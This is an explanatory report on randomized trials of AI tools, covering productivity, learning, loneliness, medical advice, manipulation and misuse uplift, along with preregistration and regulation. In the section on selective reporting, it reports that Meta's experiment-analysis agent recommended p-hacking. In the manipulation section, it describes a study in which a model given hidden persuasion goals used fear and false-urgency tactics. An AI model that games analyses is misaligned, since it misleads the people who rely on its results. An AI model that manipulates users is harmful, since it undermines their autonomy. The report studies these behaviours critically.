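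The Digital Services Act's additional obligations will soon cover at least part of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and that it remains unclear how far the obligations extend to ordinary chat. They argue that chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study an AI feature, investigating whether Google's AI Overviews divert readers from news sites.

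Researchers will learn little about a chatbot from public data, since conversations are private. Vetted researchers could ask for the results of experiments OpenAI has already run, if those bear on a systemic risk. But a right to data doesn't let them make a company withhold a feature from a random group, so outsiders still depend on the browser extensions, subscriptions and outages described earlier.

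Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. But evaluating a model, like scoring it on a benchmark, can't replace comparing people who have access to it with people who don't.

Developers could publish such comparisons voluntarily. Facebook's ad-free group and Twitter's chronological group both led to published research, but as of December 2026, no AI developer is known to publish results from a standing holdout of its assistant.

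### Selective reporting and preregistration

A developer can mislead without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs ten trials of a harmful feature, each with an 80% chance of detecting the harm. About two of the trials will find no significant harm, and the developer could publish only those.

It can also search within a single trial for a favorable result, which once took an analyst hours but takes an AI agent seconds. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyze experiments. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. It suggested, for example, removing readings from unfavorable days. Some employees encouraged this by asking for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a reason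 to exclude a particular date. In a 12-week test of a feature with no effect, there is a 26% chance that at least one week shows a significant benefit, if the weekly results are independent.

Meta now audits completed sessions for these requests. Daley and colleagues conclude that people can explore the data freely to find a fault, but should base launch decisions on the outcomes, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment.

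Preregistration lets outsiders check that a company did this. Before seeing any results, the researchers deposit a dated plan with a registry. For the memory test, the plan would state the six parts of the question, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the thresholds for stopping. The researchers can run other analyses later but must label them exploratory. To hide an unreleased feature from competitors, a company could deposit a sealed plan that the registry opens at launch.

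A registered plan doesn't stop the product from changing. Researchers had preregistered the 2020 feed experiment, but Meta made changes to the algorithm that were not part of any plan. Registration also doesn't force anyone to publish. The registry would need to include every trial that measures serious harm and set a deadline for each result, so that a missing result is obvious. An outside auditor could then compare the registry with the company's own experiment logs to find unregistered trials.

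## What trials at work have found

Companies have tested AI with customer service workers, programmers, office staff, doctors and online shoppers. Most of these trials began between 2022 and 2024 and used tools that suggested text or code for a person to accept, so their results describe an earlier generation of AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that every productivity study it reviews tested a tool of this kind rather than an agent that takes on a whole task.

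The best-known result is from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues customer support workers resolved per hour by 15%. The company introduced the assistant in stages and did not randomize who got it first, so early users may have differed from the rest.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI assistant for customer support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The assistant identified a customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a trial Alibaba ran six months later, in which an AI agent talked to customers itself under a worker's supervision.

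*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. At the time, Copilot completed code as a programmer typed. The table also includes the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* and a UCLA trial of AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes the UCLA trial.

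| Tool | Unit assigned | What the control group had | Sample and length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant (staggered rollout) | Workers, not at random | The usual tools, until their turn came | 5,172 workers | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Taobao assistant | Workers | The usual tools, including a library of standard replies | 2,895 treatment and 3,045 control workers, about 2.56 million chats; four weeks in early 2024 | Chats 1.1% shorter; ratings 0.042 points higher out of 5; no significant change in customers returning with the same problem |
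| Taobao AI agent | Workers | The usual tools | 302 treatment and 345 control workers; 17 days in August 2024 | Chats 3.2% shorter; no significant change in ratings or returning customers |
| GitHub Copilot | Developers or teams | No Copilot until later | 4,867 developers; two to eight months in 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests among adopters |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Workers within 66 firms | The same office software without Copilot | 7,137 workers; six months in 2023–2024 | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week; no significant change in meeting time or documents completed |
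| Two AI scribes | Doctors | Their usual way of writing notes | 238 doctors, about 24,000 visits per group | Time on notes down 9.5% with one scribe; no significant change with the other |

The companies that built the Taobao and Copilot tools also helped to run or analyze those trials.

### Counting everyone or only the users

The 26% in the table applies to developers who adopted Copilot because their company offered it. Among everyone assigned to treatment at Microsoft and Accenture, whether or not they adopted it, the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect was 4.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3% to 11.6%.

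The figures differ mainly because few developers used Copilot at first. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's treatment group signed up in the first two weeks, and the share didn't reach 42.5% until the company sent two more emails five months later. Cui and colleagues also included the third company in the 26% estimate and gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. The 4.7% estimate would be more useful to a manager who expected adoption to stay low. The 26% is a better guide to the effect at a company where nearly everyone uses the tool, if the remaining developers would benefit as much as the adopters did.

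Even the 26% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff affected 42% of participants. Including that trial's incomplete data lowers the estimate to 21%.

The Taobao assistant shows that the definition of use matters too. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points. Workers in the treatment group used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, and control workers had none to use, so:

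complier effect = 0.042 ÷ 0.215 = 0.195 points

If we instead average the daily rates of use across workers, the figure rises to 28.7%, because workers used the assistant more on days with fewer chats. The complier effect is then 0.042 ÷ 0.287, or 0.146 points. Ni and colleagues estimate the difference in use with a regression and report a complier effect of 0.184 points. Their headline figures for the time needed to identify a customer's problem are reductions of 8.2% from having access to the assistant and 32.3% from using it.

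The larger figures are valid only if the assistant had no effect on workers who ignored it. Ni and colleagues checked this by looking at workers in the treatment group who never used a suggestion, and found no significant effects. But workers handled about 2.7 chats at once, so time the assistant saved in one chat could let them answer other customers sooner. The calculation would attribute that benefit to the chats with AI as well.

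### Why some workers gain more than others

Less experienced workers usually gained the most, perhaps because the AI supplies knowledge that their colleagues already have. In the staggered rollout, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled workers worked faster and better with the AI, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but slightly worse. At Microsoft, Copilot raised output by 27% to 39% for recently hired developers and by 8% to 13% for the others, depending on the measure, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

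The Taobao trial appears to show a much sharper contrast. Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall effect of 0.042 points. If we count the fourth group's insignificant effect as zero, the five effects average 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect.

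The groups may have had very different numbers of ratings. Another possible cause is regression to the mean. Workers with the worst ratings one month were partly unlucky, so their ratings tend to rise the next month with or without AI. Analysts have to compare each fifth with control workers from the same fifth to avoid mistaking this rise for an effect of AI. Some other evidence also suggests that the assistant harmed top performers. Their customers returned with the same problem 0.9 percentage points more often, and the assistant made these workers slower to reply later in a chat.

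Results also depend on the task. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes an experiment in which freelance programmers, all given the same short, self-contained task, wrote a small web server 56% faster with Copilot. Experienced developers in METR's study, who worked on large projects they knew well, were slower with early-2025 tools.

Employers can influence the result by how they introduce the AI. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, the average worker with a license used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier habits. An intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate from one firm is therefore a poor forecast for another. At UCLA, doctors used the AI scribes in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those assigned one never used it. Microsoft had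 advertised that its scribe, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per visit, but DAX was the only scribe in the trial without a significant effect.

### What the control customers received

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomized experiments by a large international online retailer. Six randomized customers and one randomized products. The retailer did not share detailed data from two of the experiments, and its analysts did not report whether those results were statistically significant.

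| AI application | What the control group received | Sample and length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no customer service was available | 44,614 customers; two months | Sales up 16.3% |
| Better interpretation of searches | Basic translation of the search | 1.8 million customers; nine days per language | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | 4.8 million customers; one week per language | Sales up 2.1% |
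| Marketing messages | Standard human-written messages | 13.7 million customers; one day | No significant change in sales (+1.6%) |
| Titles for Google ads | The sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products; 12 days | No significant change in sales (−4.5%) |
| Defense against disputed payments | Human workers, mostly using templates | About 30,000 customers; two months | Success rate up 15% |
| Translation in live support chats | Support in English | About 200,000 customers; one month | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

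The chatbot had the largest effect on sales, an increase of 16.3%, but customers in its control group had nobody to ask. The increase therefore measures the value of answering customers at all, and a shop that already answers every question should expect a smaller one. In a further experiment, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. A chatbot that could pass customers on to a human sold 11.5% more than humans alone, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p < 0.1).

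For the ad titles, the retailer used a model it had not adapted to advertising, and Google users saw and clicked the ads less often. Fang and colleagues think the model left out words that shoppers search for. The marketing result is harder to interpret, because only about 40% of the treatment group received AI-written messages. Those assigned to treatment were 3% more likely to buy something, a statistically significant increase, but the change in total sales was not significant. Fang and colleagues still include this application in their estimate that AI added about $5 per customer per year.

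Where sales rose, more people bought, but the average buyer did not spend more. Customers did not return more products or give lower ratings, which makes it less likely that the AI had misled them. But the experiments were too short to show whether customers had bought earlier than they would have otherwise. Customers might also have made the extra purchases at other shops without the AI.

### Agents that handle the work themselves

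Taobao's AI agent could handle only simple requests, which made up 5.8% of chats. The treatment group's chats in this category were 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. The treatment group's remaining chats, which people handled without the agent, were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.09 points higher, probably because workers had more attention to spare.

Weighted by the number of chats, nearly two thirds of the time saved came from chats that did not involve the AI. Alibaba could detect this because it had randomized workers. If it had randomized individual chats, each worker would have handled both treatment and control chats, and the control chats would have become faster too.

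Wang and colleagues also matched chats the AI had started with similar ones people had handled throughout. When software detected that a customer was frustrated and called in a worker, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in the matched chats. Selection probably explains some of that gap, since the software picked customers who were already unhappy. The result for chats the AI finished alone is more informative, because these had gone smoothly enough to need no help. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

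The agent in that trial dates from 2024. Hua (2026) studied newer coding agents through a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a well-known coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

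Hua concludes that the higher benchmark scores did not translate into more finished work, but the study's outcome measure can't establish that. Before Fable 5 was released, the developers who later used it already had 93% of their pull requests accepted within a week, so the rate could rise by 7 points at most. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were accepted by the same developers who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Developers with a stronger model may also attempt harder tasks, which a count of pull requests would not show. The study compares two capable models, so it doesn't estimate what coding agents add compared with working without AI.

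### From activity to output

The measures that are easiest to count are often the furthest from what a firm sells. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Output tokens are the pieces of text a model produces. Their number is closer to a measure of computing used than of work done, because an agent that fails five times before succeeding uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

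The GitHub Copilot trials had a similar problem with builds, which are attempts to turn code into a working program. Builds rose by 38% among adopters, more than pull requests did. At Accenture they rose by 92%, while the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers there may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then running the program to test them. Pull requests are a better measure because a colleague usually has to review them. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%, so the additional pull requests were probably not worse.

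Workers with Microsoft 365 Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email while replying to about as many conversations. Their time in blocks without email rose by 1.4 hours, but neither the number of documents they completed nor their time in meetings changed significantly. People can reorganize their own inbox, but they need colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests another possible explanation for the meeting result. If AI summaries make meetings more useful, people may move more work into them, so unchanged meeting time could hide a benefit.

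### Why saved time may not reach the firm

A tool that greatly speeds up one step may save little time on the whole job. The Taobao assistant mainly helped workers identify the problem, which took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat. Access to the assistant saved 5.7 seconds per chat. Taobao received about 400,000 after-sales chats a day, so saving that much on every chat would total 633 hours of chat time a day. Since workers handled 2.7 chats at once, this equals about 235 hours of work, or roughly 30 eight-hour shifts, at a company with about 38,000 support workers. Wider use of the assistant would increase the saving, but more experienced workers might gain less than the new ones in the trial.

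The number of customers with problems also limits output. If workers answer faster but no more customers write in, the company gains only by paying for fewer hours, giving workers other useful work, or keeping customers it would have lost.

In other jobs, the work has to wait for somebody else. Suppose ten programmers each write 10 pull requests a week, and their reviewers can check a total of 100 a week. If AI raises each programmer's output to 12, the review queue grows by 20 every week. A trial that counted pull requests written would show a 20% gain, even though the firm releases no more software than before.

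Extra work at other times can also offset the time saved. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* cites a nonrandomized study of DAX in which doctors spent 46 fewer seconds per patient on documentation but more time on records after hours. Workers may also use the saved time to rest or to do a task more carefully. Either would be consistent with the Danish labor records, in which researchers found no large effect on pay or hours.

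A trial that randomizes workers within a firm can't measure the effect on that firm's revenue or profit, because both groups contribute to the same total. Randomizing firms would solve this but require far more firms than the 66 in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial. If annual revenue growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, detecting a 2-point effect takes 16 × 20² ÷ 2², or 1,600 firms per group.

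Teams or branches are a practical compromise, with outcomes that are closer to what the firm is trying to produce:

| Work | Easy to measure | Closer to the firm's output |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Length of chats | Problems solved without a repeat contact, per paid hour |
| Software | Tokens, builds and pull requests | Time from a request to a working release; faults found afterward |
| Office work | Hours spent on email | Projects finished on time; cost per project |
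| Medicine | Minutes spent on each note | Patients treated per day; total working hours, including evenings |
| Online retail | Clicks and sales during the test | Profit per customer over several months, after returns and the cost of the AI |

These measures should count the hours of everyone who handles the work. If a programmer saves an hour but a reviewer on another team spends an extra hour finding the mistakes, a trial that records only the programmer's time will show a gain the firm didn't get.

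## What trials of harm have found

The workplace trials mostly measured what people produced while they had the AI. Trials of harm test whether AI leaves people less skilled, lonelier, misled or in worse health. Most of them took place in classrooms, laboratories or online panels and lasted between 15 minutes and four weeks. They can show that a harm is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm a deployed product causes.

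### Learning and skill

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, by classroom, to practice math with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had used only books and notes. The hint-giving version largely avoided this loss. A developer that logged only practice scores would have counted both versions as successes.

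Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. One group could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. The other could use the web but not AI. On a test without AI immediately afterward, the control group averaged 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. By the working formula, a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.39 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for what students already knew would lower that threshold. The size of the lasting gain is therefore quite uncertain.

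Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also found losses in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, worked through 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the control group.

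Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to analyze. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but somebody who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This filter and an attention check removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people. They screened everyone on problems solved before anyone had AI, and removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (71% for the AI group, 77% for the control group) but was still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment is therefore better evidence that people did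 worse on their own than that they gave up more easily. The researchers report similar losses in their third experiment, on reading comprehension.

### What could reconcile the learning trials

The most likely explanation is that people used the AI differently. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the undergraduates who used AI as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9% as having it do the work. These 9% submitted better essays than the control group, but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

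People chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons have selection bias. In the fraction experiment, members of the AI group who said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They were probably better at fractions to begin with, since a chatbot they didn't use could hardly have taught them. Their pretest scores were not significantly higher, but the pretest contained only three easy problems. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the plain and tutoring versions.

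The trials also tested different kinds of learning. People get better at fractions by practicing, and an AI that gives them the answers takes away that practice. Undergraduates reading about carbon capture needed information and explanations, which a chatbot can provide. Students with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and 4 points more reading and searching.

How much students learn with AI also depends on how long they study. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and both spent the same amount of time on average. At home, a student with AI might finish sooner. If AI raises what a student learns per minute by 20% but cuts an hour of homework to 40 minutes, the student learns 1.2 × 40 ÷ 60 = 0.8 times as much, or 20% less.

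Finally, the undergraduates knew they would be tested, and their pay depended on how well they did, but Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount however many fractions they solved. Some of the decline in the fractions experiment may reflect irritation at losing the AI, and a test given minutes later can't show whether the decline lasts.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, tested whether a chatbot's design and the topic of conversation affect people's well-being. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent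 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

An earlier draft reported that people assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. That analysis adjusted for how long each person spent chatting, which the assignment itself had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares typical users of the engaging voice with keener-than-average users of text, which brings back the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

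The link between heavy use and worse outcomes isn't causal evidence, because nobody randomly assigned how long people talked. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for events during the month. A person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers could randomly assign different daily limits.

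The trial also can't measure how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because every participant used one. If all the versions made people equally lonelier, comparing them would show no difference. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could have caused this.

Other trials have included a control group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But with about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

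In a two-week experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues, 296 first-semester university students either texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a short journal entry each day. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, texting the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting a fellow student. That comparison matters most if people talk to chatbots instead of each other. The journal group serves as the comparison for having no chatbot.

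### Taking ChatGPT away for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the kind of abstention trial that economists had used for Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. The treatment group stopped for 14 days and the control group for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from other devices.

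Giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028). Participants who gave it up also reported meeting more people and having more social support. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result suggests that an assistant can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. It provides little evidence about people who depend on a chatbot emotionally.

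Two weeks after the trial ended, the treatment group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. The treatment group reported using AI less, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

Uneven dropout is the main weakness. By the end of the two weeks, 86% of the treatment group and 74% of the control group were still answering. Treatment members had more reason to stay, because they earned an $80 bonus for complying, while control members earned $5.71. The extra money could also have improved people's mood, although the researchers found no such improvement.

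To apply Lee bounds to these response rates, an analyst would remove 13.5% of the treatment group's answers, once from the loneliest people and once, separately, from the least lonely. If loneliness scores are roughly bell-shaped, this moves the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction, so the effect could be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15. Using changes since the start of the trial would narrow that range, but an effect of 0.10 is small enough that dropout could still account for it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data for dropout, but reweighting works only if the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference between people who left and people who stayed.

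Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the effect of stopping depended on daily use, though they relied on people's own estimates of their use. If long hours with a chatbot made heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial lonelier, we might expect heavy users to benefit most from stopping. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more.

### Manipulation

Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model could change people's minds and behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. A third then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, the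 instructions also required manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

Afterward, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The policy issues were real, but the charities, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The chatbot changed beliefs most in the investment studies. In the policy studies, it was also more persuasive than the cards and got more people to sign petitions. It was least effective in the health studies, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were made to look like reviews from a focus group. As in the workplace trials, the measured effect depends on the control group. These studies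 compared a conversation with one-sided reading, and they would probably have found larger effects if the control group had seen nothing persuasive.

In the policy studies, the chatbot used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. A developer that counts manipulative phrases in its logs may therefore learn little about how often its model changes people's minds.

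Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't show that such appeals fail, because the chatbot may have used them when people were already resisting.

Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily harmful, since good arguments can do it too. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". Participants also had little to lose beyond a small bonus. The studies show what a company or government could do by giving a chatbot a hidden goal, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary use. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one market may not predict the effect in another.

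### Medical advice to patients

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant medical condition and no better at deciding what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Across all groups, 43% of these decisions were correct. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The advice was also inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

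None of these participants was ill, and real patients may take more care. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied real patients in a trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers first randomly divided the doctors into two groups. In one group, a random half of each doctor's patients could use a chatbot before the appointment, while in the other group no patients could.

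Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. In hospital records, the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Dividing by 0.17 gives the effects on patients who used the chatbot because they were offered it (the complier effects), which are about −27 points for prescriptions and +16 points for tests.

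A possible reason is that, in the conversation logs, the chatbot attached warnings to 70% of its general mentions of medication but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time when it discussed them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability. They may be right, but some of the warnings were probably sound medical advice, especially those about antibiotics, which doctors often overprescribe.

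Patients without access to the chatbot had similar results whether or not their doctor also saw patients with access, so there was no sign of interference through the doctors. Patients who had the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the evidence was weak, and some may have sought care elsewhere. In smaller surveys, patients with the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The trial shows that a chatbot can change medical care, but it does not establish whether patients were better or worse off.

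### AI checks on clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' work during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Devex reports that diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These were errors in care, and patients might recover equally well despite them.

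In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the AI and followed their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher).

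The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups of clinicians were distributed differently across the clinics. Clinicians with the AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but only 90 of the 675 at another. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment fail, the raw comparison reflects where the clinicians worked as well as the AI's effect. The within-clinic estimate favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.

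The trial was too small to confirm a 23% reduction in failures. By the 16/r² rule for rare events, 94 failures per group are enough to detect only a change of about 41%. Confirming the 23% reduction would take about 300 failures per group, or roughly 15,000 patients, and more after allowing for patients who share clinicians.

Expert reviewers found that clinicians who had the AI recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The reviewers found no evidence that the AI caused any of the deaths or hospitalizations during the trial. They also examined 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians ignored 23% of the warnings and only partly followed another 57%, which may have limited any benefit to patients.

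### Misuse

A deployment holdout can't measure whether AI helps people commit serious crimes. Suppose one in five million users would try to use the chat service to make a weapon. A holdout of 1 million people would have an 82% chance of containing no such user. The company also wouldn't see the outcome, because offenders hide what they do and the police can rarely connect an attack to a chatbot account. Any such user in the holdout could open another account or use a rival's model.

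More common crimes such as fraud involve more offenders, but the last two problems remain. Victims could also be in either group or not use the service at all, so comparing users' outcomes would miss most of the harm.

Researchers instead run laboratory uplift trials, in which volunteers with an AI model or only the internet attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. This measures one part of the risk:

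expected harm = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

An uplift trial estimates how much AI changes volunteers' chance of success at tasks that stand in for harmful ones. It can't show whether AI persuades more people to attempt harm, or whether the volunteers' success rates apply to determined criminals.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Detecting even a doubling of the internet group's rate would take about 226 people per group, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Today's models are also more capable than those tested.

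### What a developer's holdout could confirm

The table shows what a developer could randomize to test for each harm among real users, and which outcome data the test would need. The sample sizes come from the working formula.

| Possible harm | What to randomize | Outcome data | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learn less | Whether the chatbot gives hints or answers by default | Exam scores from schools | 400 for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations; about 2,300 if the developer assigns classrooms of 25 |
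| People become lonelier | A feature such as memory, or a daily time limit | Questionnaires, including answers from people who stop using the service | 1,600 for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations |
| Patients get worse care | Access to a medical chatbot, or AI checks for clinicians | Hospital records and follow-up interviews | At least 15,000 for a 23% change in an outcome that affects 2% of patients |
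| The chatbot manipulates people | A safeguard against manipulative tactics | Purchases, investments and donations, mostly held by other companies | Depends on the outcome |
| Criminals become more capable | Nothing that would give a useful answer | Crimes that offenders hide | Not feasible |

Learning is the effect the developer could test soonest. It could give a random group of student accounts hints instead of ordinary answers and leave the rest unchanged. Some students would get the answers from another chatbot, but the developer would still measure the effect of changing its own default. It would need consent from students or their parents. It would also need exam results from schools, because practice scores from its own logs would be misleading, as they would have been in the Turkish trial.

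A trial that measures loneliness needs few participants by a large developer's standards, but they have to keep answering questionnaires. The chat service could add questions about loneliness to its memory test. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal trial of personalized chatbots, has already tested memory and measured closeness, over-reliance and self-disclosure. Its main results held up when the researchers adjusted for how often people used other chatbots. Such an adjustment wouldn't help the chat service if many people in its control group used other chatbots that had memory.

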